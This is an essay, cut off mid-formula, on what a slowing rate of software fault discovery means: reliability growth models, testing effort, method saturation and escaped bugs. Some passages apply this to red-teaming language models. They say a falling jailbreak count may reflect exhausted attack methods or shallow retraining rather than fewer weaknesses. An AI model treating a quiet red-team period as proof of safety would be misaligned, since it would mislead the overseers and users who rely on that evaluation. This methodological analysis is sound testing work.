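# When testing stops finding defects: exhausted methods and exhausted faults

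## What can a flattening discovery curve mean?

When testers run or inspect a program to find its defects before users do, they usually find new ones quickly at first and then more slowly, and eventually weeks may pass with nothing new. The slowdown can mean that few defects remain, that the testers have found everything their methods can find, or that they are testing less. Managers often take it as a sign that the product is nearly ready, and statisticians have built models that use it to estimate how many defects remain. A slowdown is equally ambiguous when developers, before releasing a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), try to provoke harmful behaviour from it and succeed less and less often.

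A fault is a defect in a system that can cause wrong behaviour when an input or condition triggers it. A failure is an observed instance of that behaviour. If a billing program gets the length of February wrong in leap years, the error in the code is the fault and each wrong invoice is a failure. One fault can therefore cause thousands of failures, so anyone counting faults has to exclude repeat reports. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the problem reports from testing at the computer maker Tandem described either a known defect or no defect.

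A testing method is a way of choosing tests and recognising failures. Feeding a program random input and watching for crashes is one method; having a colleague read the code is another. A method's reach is the set of faults it could reveal if it ran without limit. A tester who watches only for crashes will never notice the leap-year fault, because the program prints the wrong invoice without crashing. A method is saturated when it finds almost nothing new, whether or not faults remain.

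The discovery curve plots the cumulative number of distinct faults found against time or testing effort (person-hours, processor time or number of tests). A plateau is a stretch of the curve where few or no new faults appear.

### The Goel–Okumoto model

A software reliability growth model uses the record of failures found in testing to estimate how many faults remain or how often the system will fail. An analyst picks a formula for the shape of the discovery curve, adjusts its constants to fit the failures found so far, and reads off the level where the curve would flatten out.

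Goel and Okumoto published one of the best-known formulas in 1979. They supposed that a program starts with a total of *a* faults, and that testing brings each remaining fault to light at the same constant rate *b*. Developers fix each fault at once and add no new ones. If m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, then a − m(t) faults remain. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the resulting rate of discovery as

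dm/dt = b(a − m(t)),

and, since nobody has found anything at time zero, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Take a program with 100 faults and a detection rate of 0.05 per fault per day. On the first day the testers find faults at a rate of 0.05 × 100, or 5 a day. Each fix leaves fewer faults to find, so the rate drops in step with the number remaining:

| Day | Faults found | Faults remaining | New faults per day |
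| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 20 | 63 | 37 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 86 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 95 | 5 | 0.25 |

In this model, discovery slows only because the faults are running out. Concluding from a low discovery rate that few faults remain depends on *b* staying the same throughout and applying to every fault in the program.

The example supplies *a* and *b*, but a real test team has to estimate both from a list of what it found and when. Wood fitted the model week by week to a Tandem product he called Release 1. He scaled all his figures for confidentiality, so that testing of this release found 100 defects. The estimated total was 98 after ten weeks, 139 after seventeen, and 133 at the end. He found that estimates generally settled only after about 60 per cent of the test period.

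The choice of formula can matter even more. In *A Logistic Fault-Dependent Detection Software Reliability Model* (2018), Pham fitted a dozen formulas to the same 21 weeks of test data, in which testers found 43 faults. Goel and Okumoto's formula gave a total of about 94 faults, leaving some 50 to find, while Pham's own gave just under 44, leaving one. Pham's formula fitted the data much better, partly because discovery began slowly and then sped up, a pattern the Goel–Okumoto curve cannot reproduce. But Pham compared the formulas on faults already found, and a close fit to those is weak evidence about how many remain.

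A discovery curve can also flatten briefly by chance. The formula gives an expected count, and actual finds vary around it. At day 60 of the worked example, the probability of finding no new faults for a full week is about 23 per cent. In Pham's data, testers found nothing in weeks 18 and 19, then three faults in week 20, with 416 hours of testing in each of those weeks. A plateau therefore has to last a while before it needs an explanation other than chance.

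### How a manager reads the curve

McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) describes the commercial problem as avoiding both releasing poor software early and releasing good software late. A flattening curve gives teams firmer grounds than instinct for deciding when to release. Kan's *In-Process Metrics for Software Testing*, a chapter on practice at IBM's Rochester laboratory, describes an early peak in defect arrivals followed by an early decline to a low level as a good pattern. It treats the tail of the curve as especially informative about quality after release.

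Goel and Okumoto turned this reading into a calculation, which *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing using Fault Tolerance* (2009) sets out. Let c₁ be the cost of fixing a fault during testing, c₂ the cost of fixing it after release, and c₃ the cost of a day's testing. If the product has a lifetime L and the manager releases it on day T, the expected cost is

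c₁m(T) + c₂(m(L) − m(T)) + c₃T.

One more day of testing costs c₃ and catches about m′(T) faults before release, where m′(T) is the discovery rate on day T. Each fault caught early saves c₂ − c₁, so testing stops paying for itself once the discovery rate falls to c₃/(c₂ − c₁). With made-up but plausible prices of $1,000 for a fix during testing (c₁), $9,000 for a fix after release (c₂) and $2,000 for a day's testing (c₃), the threshold is 0.25 faults a day. The program in the worked example reaches it on day 60. With 95 faults fixed, an estimated 5 remaining, and a test team that now costs more than it saves, the manager approves the release.

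A model fitted to the whole discovery curve sometimes estimates the remaining defects very well. Testing of Tandem's Release 1 found no new defects in its last two weeks, leaving the total at 100, although the testers worked 359 hours in each, the same as the week before. The fitted model predicted 33 more defects, and 34 were reported in the first year after release, including some reports still awaiting analysis. About a quarter of the known defects were therefore still in the product when the curve went flat, though someone looking only at the end of the curve might have concluded that there were none.

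I would not lean too hard on that match, though.

Wood adapted the model or the data for the other releases, but conceded that no single procedure had worked for all of them. For Release 2 taken alone, the model predicted 64 further defects but only 8 appeared; that release was a preliminary version that very few customers used. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of methods for US defence systems, said such models were of "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because fixes sometimes introduce new faults. It also warned that test failures may misrepresent a program's reliability if the testing was not comprehensive.

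### Three programs with the same curve

Kan names three things that determine how many defects are found in testing: how effective the tests are, how far testing has progressed, and how many defects the code contains. A change in any of them can change the shape of the curve, and the worked example can be rebuilt to show how closely the curves from different causes can match.

| Program | Faults at the start | Why discovery slowed | Found by day 60 | Remaining |
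| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | Few faults remain | 95 | 5 |
| B | 160 | The method is saturated, with 60 faults outside its reach | 95 | 65 |
| C | 200 | Testing has slackened | 95 | 105 |

Program A is the one already described. In program B the method can reveal 100 of the 160 faults, at the same pace as in A. The other 60 never cause a failure that the testers could notice, so they don't appear in the data. An analyst who fits the Goel–Okumoto formula will get *a* = 100, which is the correct number of faults the method can reveal but a bad estimate of the total. Strictly speaking, the method is close to saturation in program A too, but there it doesn't distort the estimate.

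Program C has 200 faults, all within reach, and each is half as easy to find as a fault in A. Discovery again starts at 5 a day. The testers gradually move to other projects, and by day 60 they work a little under a tenth of their original hours. If their hours decline in the right pattern, the discovery curve matches A's exactly. Had the team kept up its effort, it would have found about 155 faults by day 60 and would still be finding about one a day.

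These numbers were chosen to make the three curves coincide. Real projects mix the causes, but each one does occur. In the last two weeks of testing Tandem's Release 4, the testers found one defect, but they logged only 68 hours in total, compared with an average of almost 600 a week over the whole period. We can conclude little from a low defect count after so little testing. Slackening is the easiest of the three causes to check for, because a team that records its hours can plot defects found against hours of testing instead of calendar time.

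Plotting the curve against effort does not distinguish A from B, because the testers in both work at full strength. Wood observed that the defects Tandem's customers found tended to involve configurations that testers could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running continuously for months. Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001), in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*, argued that every testing technique has a limit, and that growth models give overly optimistic estimates when testing continues past it, because they count hours of unproductive tests as evidence of reliability. In a simulated program with planted faults, the Goel–Okumoto model at one point overstated the probability of failure-free operation by about a third. On a real program of about 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, the overstatement was smaller, between 3 and 12 per cent. The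 size of the error evidently varies a great deal, and a manager cannot determine it from a flat curve.

### Why the cause matters for a release

For program A, release is sensible because another 30 days of testing would find only about 4 faults. For program C, the manager should bring the testers back, since the existing tests can still find many faults. Program B needs a different test method, because another 60 days of the same tests would find nearly all of the 5 faults still within their reach but none of the other 60. The manager can't see this from the curve. Kan's advice allows for this case by treating a defect rate below that of earlier releases as good news only when the testing is certainly at least as effective as before.

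The harm the 60 faults do depends on who uses the program. Customers who use it much as the testers did may rarely encounter them, while those with unusual configurations will encounter some by accident. An attacker looking for a security hole has a strong reason to try methods the testers did not, and needs only one exploitable fault.

The developer of a language model faces the same decision. Before release, a red team of people or programs attacks the model to find harmful behaviour. The team looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose it finds many jailbreaks in the first week and almost none in the sixth, after the developer has retrained the model against each one. The model may now have few weaknesses, the team may have used up the kinds of attack it knows, or its best members may have moved to another project.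 After release, outsiders can try any attack they like.

The Goel–Okumoto formula applies only loosely to language models. It requires a countable set of faults, and it is often unclear what counts as one fault in a language model. A thousand wordings of a single trick might be a thousand faults or one. The formula also assumes that every discovered fault is completely repaired, whereas retraining may stop the wordings that the red team found without removing the underlying weakness. So a developer who reads a falling count of jailbreaks as a falling count of weaknesses is relying on a stronger assumption than the manager of program A. The mistake can also be harder to undo, because a developer who has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) cannot correct the copies that other people have already downloaded.

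## Why does a testing method stop finding faults while faults remain?

Program B, with its 60 faults that the testers could never notice, is an example of what the software engineer Boris Beizer named the pesticide paradox in 1990. He wrote in his textbook *Software Testing Techniques* that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual." textarcana (2011) posted the passage online as *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out*. The name compares these bugs to insects that survive a pesticide, since spraying the same chemical again kills few of them.

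In Beizer's account, a collection of tests wears out mainly because programmers change their habits. When they hear about their bugs, they write fewer of that kind, so the next release contains fewer of the bugs the old tests were good at catching. Better feedback makes the tests wear out faster. The software improves, but Beizer thought its complexity would then grow to the limit of what people could manage, and that the bugs would grow more complex with it. He described a familiar horror story, without naming a case, in which a company ships what it believes is its best-tested release, which then fails worse than any before. He recommended keeping statistics on bugs by type, because a team without them cannot know how worn out its tests are.

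Later writers often use the idea more narrowly. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international body that certifies testers, cites Beizer for the principle that repeating the same tests finds fewer and fewer new defects. In the blog post *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a tester objected that this is a different claim from Beizer's and not much of a paradox, since anyone who keeps asking the same question will usually get the correct answer. A fixed list of 500 tests has nothing more to find once the program passes all 500, and the tester can fix that by writing 500 more of the same sort. Beizer's law predicts that new tests of the same sort will eventually stop finding defects too, however many the tester writes.

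Old tests are still important for confirming that particular corrected faults have not returned. Meyer (2008), in *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, complained that faults tend to come back after programmers have corrected them, and he recommended turning every failure into a permanent test. ISTQB allows the same exception. A suite of these regression tests may find nothing for a year and still be useful, but it gives almost no information about other faults. A team that counts a year of clean regression runs as testing effort will flatten its discovery curve without having looked for new faults.

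### Rare faults and unreachable faults

Beizer's law does not explain where the residue comes from, but *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing*, by the computer scientists Groce and Regehr, offers an explanation. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on large numbers of generated or mutated inputs. Groce and Regehr had often seen a fuzzer find many bugs in a program, then fewer as developers fixed them, until it found almost none. A different fuzzer would then find many more bugs in the same program.

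A testing method stops finding faults partly because the remaining ones are rarely triggered. Groce and Regehr say that how often random inputs trigger different bugs follows a power law, in which a few bugs turn up constantly and many others hardly ever do. Developers soon fix the common ones, and each further bug takes far more computing to find than the last. Suppose a program crashes only when one 32-bit number in its input has a particular value. A fuzzer that picks the number at random has one chance in about 4.3 billion on each try, so at 1,000 tests a second it needs about 50 days on average. For a 64-bit number, the average is more than 500 million years.

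A given fuzzer can never find some other bugs, even with infinite computing time. Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs to test compilers, cannot write code that compares two strings of text, so it will never find a bug in how the GCC compiler optimises such comparisons. Similarly, a fuzzer that tests image compressors only with single-coloured squares, 1,000 pixels to a side, will probably miss most bugs.

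The 64-bit crash is within the fuzzer's reach, because reach assumes unlimited running time, and the string-comparison bug is outside it. A tester with limited running time will find neither, but the remedies differ. Groce and Regehr would usually rather face unreachable bugs than rare ones, because a tester can modify the fuzzer to produce the missing kind of input. The tester can often spot the gap by looking at code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have executed. With rare bugs, testers typically don't know which inputs would trigger them, and adjusting the fuzzer's probabilities is often guesswork.

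Groce and Regehr seem to have met both kinds while fuzzing solc, a compiler for the smart-contract language Solidity. They began in early February and found a few bugs at once, then nothing new for several days. On 21 February they added several mutators, which are rules for altering one input to make another, and bugs appeared again. After that, more than a month of fuzzing and well over a billion compilations produced only a few more, which were presumably just rare. On 14 May they replaced the fuzzer's starting files, a set of syntax tests, with every Solidity file in the project's test directory. New bugs turned up, including some that had effectively been out of reach because they were in SMTChecker, a component the fuzzer had not been exercising at all.

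### Why the discovery curve cannot reveal reach

The Goel–Okumoto formula makes it possible to say exactly what a discovery curve leaves undetermined. Suppose a program has *a* faults and the method can reach a share *p* of them, each at the constant rate *b*. The other (1 − p)a faults add nothing to the curve, so the expected number found by time t is

m(t) = pa(1 − e^(−bt)).

An analyst who tries to estimate *p* and *a* separately will fail, because they appear only as a product. Using the exact date of every find doesn't help. In the Goel–Okumoto model, finds arrive independently at the rate m′(t) = pab·e^(−bt), so the likelihood of finding n faults at times t₁, …, tₙ and no others by time T is

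(pab)ⁿ · e^(−b(t₁ + … + tₙ)) · e^(−pa(1 − e^(−bT))).

Doubling *a* and halving *p* leaves this expression unchanged. More testing with the same method can sharpen the estimates of *pa* and *b*, but it can't determine *p* and *a* separately. An analyst can include a prior opinion about *p* in the calculation, but for any given value of *pa*, the data won't change that opinion.

The programs below all have *pa* = 100 and *b* = 0.05 a day, and testers have found 95 faults in each by day 60. The first two are programs A and B. The last column applies if testers introduce a second method on day 60 that detects each remaining fault at a rate of 0.05 a day.

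| Share within reach (p) | Faults at the start (a) | Remaining at day 60 | New faults per day, old method | New faults per day, second method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 | 160 | 65 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 305 | 0.25 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 905 | 0.25 | 45 |

If the program began with 100 faults, the second method does no better than the old one. If it began with 400, the rate of discovery immediately jumps about sixtyfold. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the curve implies a minimum of about 100 faults at the start, but no maximum.

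Very rare faults are almost as well hidden as unreachable ones. Suppose the old method could reach the 300 faults previously assumed unreachable in the 400-fault program, but each had a detection rate of only 0.00001 a day. Over 60 days they would add 300 × 0.0006, or 0.18, to the expected number of finds. The testers would have about a one in six chance of finding even one of them, and no fit to the curve would detect their contribution.

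The difference would appear after release. If 10,000 customers each used the program as much in a day as the test team did, and in the same way, they would run into nearly 30 of the rare faults on the first day. They would find an unreachable fault only if they used the program in ways the testers had not, or noticed failures that the testers' method could not recognise.

The same ambiguity makes the successful forecast for Tandem's Release 1 harder to interpret. The model forecast how many defects the existing tests would eventually have found, but many of the defects that customers reported may have been ones those tests could not have found. The two totals can match even if they counted different defects.

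### Discounting unproductive tests

Reliability growth models treat lengthening gaps between failures as a sign of growing reliability. But the gaps also lengthen when testing saturates because testers keep running tests much like earlier ones, and the models then overestimate reliability. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using a record of which code the tests executed, information that the discovery curve lacks.

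To apply the correction, testers record three things after each test: the processor time used, the failures seen and the blocks of code executed (a block is a stretch of instructions with no branches). A test that causes a failure or reaches a new block keeps its full running time. The analyst treats any other test as ineffective and shrinks its time by a factor that depends on how failures have been accumulating with time and with coverage. The analyst then enters the adjusted times into the usual growth model. Malaiya (1994) described an earlier version, which simply excluded tests that did not increase coverage.

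Chen and colleagues first tried this on a simulated program, a flow graph of 1,000 nodes. They gave each node one probability that its fault would corrupt the program's state and another that the corruption would spread. They then ran random tests and removed faults as these caused failures. Next, they tried it on two real programs. One was flight-control software for landing airliners. Independent teams had written five versions of it, which totalled 7,000 lines and had 30 faults. The other was the European Space Agency program, which lets users describe arrays of antennas and had 33 faults. The table shows how much the Goel–Okumoto model overestimated reliability (the probability of failure-free operation).

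| Program | Point of measurement | Overestimate before correction | Overestimate after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | 270,000 time units | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Simulated | 300,000 time units | 29.3% | 2.9% |
| Autopilot | Worst of three points | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| Antenna | End of testing | 3.1% | 2.1% |

On the simulated program at 270,000 units, the uncorrected model estimated reliability at about 0.91 when the true figure was about 0.68, and the correction removed the whole error. Chen and colleagues also tried the Musa–Okumoto model, in which later fixes improve reliability less than earlier ones. Its overestimate at the same point was smaller, and the correction reduced it from 12.2 to 0.55 per cent.

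The autopilot results are much less impressive. At the worst point, the true reliability for a flight of 265 seconds was about 0.45. The Goel–Okumoto model gave 0.90 before correction and 0.83 after it, still far too high. Chen and colleagues attributed the modest gain to measuring late in testing, when very few faults remained. That may be right, but the program still failed on more than half of its simulated flights, so it evidently had a serious fault left. The antenna program's estimates needed less correction. Across four measurements, the correction reduced the overestimates to between 0.0 and 2.1 per cent, but it helped least at the end of testing, when a manager would be deciding whether to release.

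A bigger limitation is that Chen and colleagues measured true reliability on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, although one of their reasons for the correction was that customers may use a program differently from testers. A fault that those inputs could never trigger would not have caused failures in testing or lowered the measured reliability. The experiments therefore show that the correction can improve a forecast of how often a program fails on inputs like the tests, but they provide no evidence that it can detect faults that the testing method cannot trigger.

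Coverage is also an unreliable sign of whether a test was worth running. Groce and Regehr describe compiler fuzzing runs that keep finding new paths through the code, presumably new ways for the compiler to reject bad input, but seldom find an interesting bug. A correction that measured coverage by paths would count those tests in full. Conversely, tests that add no coverage can still find bugs, because bugs that depend on particular sequences of steps can remain after every line has been executed. Discounting such tests could make the program look less reliable than it is.

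Meyer saw little evidence that higher coverage is related to quality. He pointed to studies in which modules with higher coverage often had more faults, usually because the team already knew they were troublesome. Chen and colleagues relied on studies in which fault detection rose with coverage. Both can be right, since a team may test a troublesome module more, and those tests may still find more faults than a smaller set would have. Chen and colleagues also proposed using their method to detect saturation, so that testers would know when to switch to another technique, which doesn't require an accurate reliability figure.

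### Which bugs escape testing

Bugs that users reported after release provide more direct evidence of what testing misses. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 such bugs from open-source C, C++ and Java projects with an equal number that the same projects had caught before release. They did this partly because researchers tend to design and tune testing tools using faults that existing tools already catch.

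They sorted the bugs automatically, using the labels on each report, its wording and who filed it. Steps to reproduce the problem or a description of the user's operating system counted as signs of an escaped bug, while a mention of a failed automated test counted as a sign of a caught one. They discarded reports with conflicting signs. They checked 400 cases by hand and found 12 errors.

The clearest difference was the age of the code. For a random pair of one escaped bug and one caught bug, the escaped bug is in the older function about 81 per cent of the time in the C and C++ projects and about 69 per cent of the time in the Java projects. (These percentages are converted from the study's effect sizes, a Cliff's δ of 0.63 and 0.39, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every escaped bug is in older code than every caught one.) In C and C++, the functions with escaped bugs had also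 changed more. The size and complexity of a function made very little difference in either group of projects, which counts against the idea that bugs escape because the code is long and complicated.

Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions about the program's state, the order of events and the behaviour of other components. A programmer makes a change that looks correct and passes the tests but breaks one of these assumptions, and the failure appears only in real use. If so, the existing tests could not have caught many of the escaped bugs, however long they ran. The study did not measure assumptions, so this is an interpretation.

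Some of the age difference probably comes from how the two groups are defined. Testing before release tends to catch bugs in newly written code. An escaped bug is recorded only when a user reports it after release, and by then the surrounding code is older.

Escaped bugs also took longer to resolve. Their reports stayed open for a median of 25 days in C and C++ and 28 days in Java, compared with 14 days for caught bugs in both groups. This fits Beizer's description of the remaining bugs as subtler, but the difference could also come from who reports the bugs. Project members may open a report for a bug they already understand and are about to fix, and the most common closing time for caught bugs in C and C++ was zero days. A report from an outside user may stay open for weeks before anyone reproduces the problem.

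Even this collection omits faults that neither testers nor users have triggered, and those faults may differ from the escaped bugs as much as the escaped bugs differ from the ones that testing caught.

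## Does counting testing effort explain the plateau?

In program C, the discovery curve flattened because the testers gradually moved to other projects. A growth model can allow for this by counting testing effort instead of days. Yamada, Ohtera and Narihisa built such a model in *A Testing-Effort Dependent Reliability Model for Computer Programs* (1986) because they thought existing models represented changes in testing effort poorly. They assumed that the number of faults found per unit of effort is proportional to the number still in the program, so a week without testing doesn't change the estimate of remaining faults.

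### Replacing days with effort

Let w(t) be the effort that testers spend per day at time t, and let W(t) be the total they have spent by then. Suppose each unit of effort finds a fixed share *r* of the remaining faults. In a short time dt the testers spend w(t)dt units, so they find a share r·w(t)dt of the a − m(t) faults that remain. The rate of discovery is therefore

dm/dt = r·w(t)·(a − m(t)).

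Dividing both sides by a − m(t) and integrating from time zero, when all *a* faults remain, gives

ln[(a − m(t))/a] = −r[W(t) − W(0)],

and rearranging gives the number of faults found:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−r[W(t) − W(0)])).

This is the Goel–Okumoto formula with effort in place of time. If the testers work equally hard every day, w(t) is a constant w, the old rate *b* equals r·w, and the two models are identical. The W(0) term is there because some formulas for effort start above zero.

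### Effort can run out before the faults do

If a program has 100 faults, a detection rate of 0.02 per tester-day and a budget of 50 tester-days, the testers will find 100(1 − e^(−1)), or about 63, faults and leave 37. Testing finds 2 faults per tester-day at the start and would still find about 0.74 per tester-day when the budget runs out.

Suppose five testers start the work and the manager gradually moves them elsewhere, so that daily effort falls by about 10 per cent a day.

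| Day | Tester-days per day | Tester-days spent | Faults found | New faults per day | New faults per tester-day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 32 | 47 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 43 | 58 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 48 | 61 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

Most of the apparent plateau comes from the drop in staffing. By day 30 the number of faults found per day has fallen about fiftyfold, and someone looking only at calendar time would expect the total to level off at about 63. But the number found per tester-day has fallen by only a little over 60 per cent.

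If a tester-day costs $2,000 and repair costs are the same as for program A, the threshold is again 0.25 faults, but per tester-day. The team would reach that threshold after about 104 tester-days, with 12 or 13 faults remaining, so the manager has paid for less than half of the worthwhile testing.

A team should therefore plot its findings against effort. An even more useful graph plots new faults per unit of effort against the total number of faults found so far. Since dm/dW = r(a − m), the model predicts a straight line that reaches zero at *a*. In the example, the line starts at 2, passes through 0.74 when the testers have found 63 faults, and would reach zero at 100. If real data bend away from a straight line, *r* has probably changed, and the estimate of *a* is unreliable.

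### Four curves for effort

A team can put its logged hours directly into the formula. To forecast future discoveries, a manager also has to estimate the team's future effort. Researchers have mainly used four curves for this. In these curves, N is the total effort the team will eventually spend, and the other letters are constants that set the shape.

| Curve | Effort spent by time t | Pattern of daily effort |
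| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | N(1 − e^(−βt)) | Falls from the first day |
| Rayleigh | N(1 − e^(−βt²/2)) | Rises from zero to a peak, then falls |
| Weibull | N(1 − e^(−βt^k)) | Depends on k: exponential if k = 1, Rayleigh if k = 2 |
| Logistic | N/(1 + Ae^(−αt)) | Rises to a peak at time (ln A)/α, then falls as it rose |

The exponential, Rayleigh and Weibull curves all assume that a team uses up its remaining testing effort, N − W, at some rate g(t), so that dW/dt = g(t)(N − W). A constant g gives the exponential curve, and a g that grows in proportion to time gives the Rayleigh curve. Yamada and colleagues chose the Weibull curve because it is flexible.

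In *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007) preferred the logistic curve, partly because some Weibull curves have a peak, which they had come to regard as unrealistic for a test team. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Huang, Kuo and Chen (1997), in *Analysis of a Software Reliability Growth Model with Logistic Testing-Effort Function*, had located the problem at values of k of 3 or more and noted that k is usually no more than 2.5 on real projects.

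The other reasons for using the logistic curve are better. It starts above zero, which suits projects where people did some testing before anyone kept formal records. It had also described effort fairly accurately in a survey of about two dozen projects from 1978 to 1980, and it fitted the logged hours better than the Rayleigh curve on both projects that Huang and colleagues examined in 2007.

All four curves level off at N, since no company tests a product forever. In the model, some faults therefore always remain undetected, even after unlimited time. If W(0) is zero, ae^(−rN) faults remain, which is the 37 in the example.

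### The PL/I project

One of the 2007 data sets comes from a database application that Ohba described in 1984, with about 1,317,000 lines written in the programming language PL/I. Over 19 weeks, the testers used 47.65 hours of processor time and removed 328 faults. After a long period of further testing, the count reached 358. Researchers have reused these data many times, partly because they can check their estimates against the later count.

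Huang and colleagues (1997) compared several estimates of the total. The typical error in the table below is the root mean square difference between the fitted curve and the actual cumulative count.

| Model | Estimated total | Excess over 358 | Typical error, in faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic effort | 394 | 10% | 10.9 |
| Exponential growth | 455 | 27% | 14.4 |
| Rayleigh effort | 459 | 28% | 16.4 |
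| Goel–Okumoto | 563 | 57% | 12.6 |
| Weibull effort | 565 | 58% | 11.0 |

The logistic version did best in this table on both measures. But the Weibull version fitted the record almost as well and gave a total 171 faults higher. They use the same growth formula and data and differ only in how they smooth the hours. So counting effort doesn't guarantee a better estimate, and a close fit is again weak evidence about how many faults remain. The exponential growth model in the second row has no effort curve. Its published constants reproduce the 328 faults only if time is measured in processor hours, so it amounts to putting the recorded hours straight into the Goel–Okumoto formula.

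Huang and colleagues also listed the inflection S-shaped model, an older formula in which discovery can speed up before it slows down. It has no effort curve either, and its estimate of 389 was slightly closer to 358 than the logistic estimate was.

Comparing the models' estimates with 358 is a little unfair, because the models estimate how many faults existed and 358 is how many were found. With the constants from 1997, the logistic model implies that testers would eventually find about 349 of an estimated 394 faults before the testing effort ran out, which is within 3 per cent of the later count. The other 45 would remain. The true total is unknown, and if it was well above 358, the higher estimates were less wrong than they look.

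The same constants roughly explain why discovery slowed on this project. On the fitted curves, effort peaked a little after week 11 at 3.1 processor hours a week, when testers were finding about 19 faults a week. By week 19, effort had fallen to 1.6 hours and discovery to about 4 faults, and the number of faults found per hour had fallen from 6.2 to 2.7. Effort and faults per hour both fell by roughly half, so reduced testing and the depletion of faults contributed about equally to the slowdown, at least on these smoothed curves. Actual hours in any one week could have been quite different.

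The 2007 paper used a different fitting method, maximum likelihood, and the logistic version again had the smallest mean squared error on the PL/I data, as well as the smallest on Tandem's Release 1. Huang and colleagues then added effort to the delayed S-shaped model, in which testers first notice a failure and later isolate the fault behind it. Ohba had reported that this model can fit badly when effort varies. Replacing time with logistic effort reduced its mean squared error on both projects, which is some evidence that effort matters whichever growth formula an analyst uses.

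They also dropped the assumption that fixes never introduce faults. On the PL/I project, they estimated that developers introduced about one new fault for every 100 they removed, too few to make much difference. They advised project managers to run several models side by side, because no single model is accurate in all circumstances and managers can't tell in advance which will be best.

### A forecast of two remaining faults

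System T1 was a command-and-control program of 21,700 instructions. Nine programmers at the Rome Air Development Center, a US Air Force laboratory, tested it for 21 weeks, using about 25.3 processor hours, and removed 136 faults. The logistic model that Huang and colleagues fitted in 1997 estimated a total of 138, which left two to find. But *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) reported that a total of 188 faults had been removed after three and a half years.

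Reduced testing effort cannot explain the missing 50 faults, because the model already accounted for effort. The fitted detection rate was 0.145 per processor hour. If 52 faults had remained and each had been that easy to find, one more hour of testing would have uncovered about seven, but the fitted curve had dropped to about one fault every two hours. The extra faults must have been much harder to find than the first 136, impossible for the tests to detect, or introduced later by developers, and the counts alone are not enough to determine which.

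The model estimated more faults than people later found on the PL/I project, and far fewer on T1. A manager who relied on the T1 estimate would have released the program believing that testing had removed nearly 99 per cent of its faults, when it had removed at most 72 per cent of those that eventually turned up.

### Treating every hour as the same

The weak point is the assumption that *r* is constant. It means that every hour of testing is equally good at finding every fault, which is often untrue in real projects. Kuo, Huang and Lyu (2001), in *Framework for Modeling Software Reliability, Using Various Testing-Efforts and Fault-Detection Rates*, estimated how the detection rate per unit of effort changed over time in 14 sets of project data. The rate tended to rise in five and fall in six, and stayed roughly constant in three.

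Kuo and colleagues suggested that testers of a small program may become more skilled as they go, which raises the rate at which they find faults. On a large program, they suggested, testers may remove the easy faults early and then struggle with the rest, which lowers the rate. Kuo and colleagues also saw sudden peaks and dips, which they thought might come from changes in the tests, the test team or the software.

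They responded by letting *r* vary with time, and the best of these versions fitted the PL/I data better than the constant-rate models did. Other models let *r* jump at change points. *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point* (Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar, 2023), for example, combines change points with testing effort. A variable *r* makes the model more realistic but gives an analyst more ways to explain the same slowdown. If testers find fewer faults per hour, fewer faults may remain, or the remaining ones may be harder to find.

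Neither approach helps with a fault that the tests cannot trigger, since its detection rate is zero however many hours the testers work. For program B, the graph of new faults per hour against faults found is a straight line that reaches zero at 100 faults, the product *pa*, although the program started with 160.

Work on an older effort-based model supports the same conclusion. In *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates*, Chen, Mathur and Rego studied Musa's basic execution time model, which measures testing by how long a program runs. They found that its reliability estimates still depended on which testing method had produced the failures, and concluded that such models need additional data from testing.

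Huang and Lyu did include new methods in their calculation of when to release a program, but only as a number that the manager supplies. They supposed that a new tool or technique would let the team find an additional fraction P of faults before release. The tool is worth buying when it costs less than

P·m(T)·(c₂ − c₁),

where m(T) is the number of faults that the team would find without it by the release date T. For the team that found 63 faults in 50 tester-days, with a saving of $8,000 per fault, a tool that finds an extra 10 per cent is worth about $50,000. One that finds an extra 60 per cent, which would bring the total to 101, is impossible if the program really had 100 faults and a bargain at $250,000 if it had 400. The manager has to choose P before buying the tool, and the record of hours and faults from the old tests gives no way to estimate it.

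## Can a statistical model detect that the testing has changed?

When testers start using a new tool, the change should show in the discovery curve. A change point is the statistical term for the moment when a process starts to behave differently. According to *Trade-off Assessment between Model Adequacy and Complexity*, by Nagaraju, Pritchard and colleagues, Page introduced change-point models in 1954 and Zhao first applied them to software reliability in 1993. These models can detect afterwards that testers began to find faults faster or more slowly. They are much less useful for working out why, and the standard version cannot represent a method that reaches new faults.

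### A jump in the detection rate

The basic model is the Goel–Okumoto model with one alteration. Testing brings each remaining fault to light at rate b₁ until time τ, and at rate b₂ afterwards. At time τ, ae^(−b₁τ) faults remain. From then on the remainder shrinks by a further factor of e^(−b₂(t − τ)), so for t > τ the expected number found is

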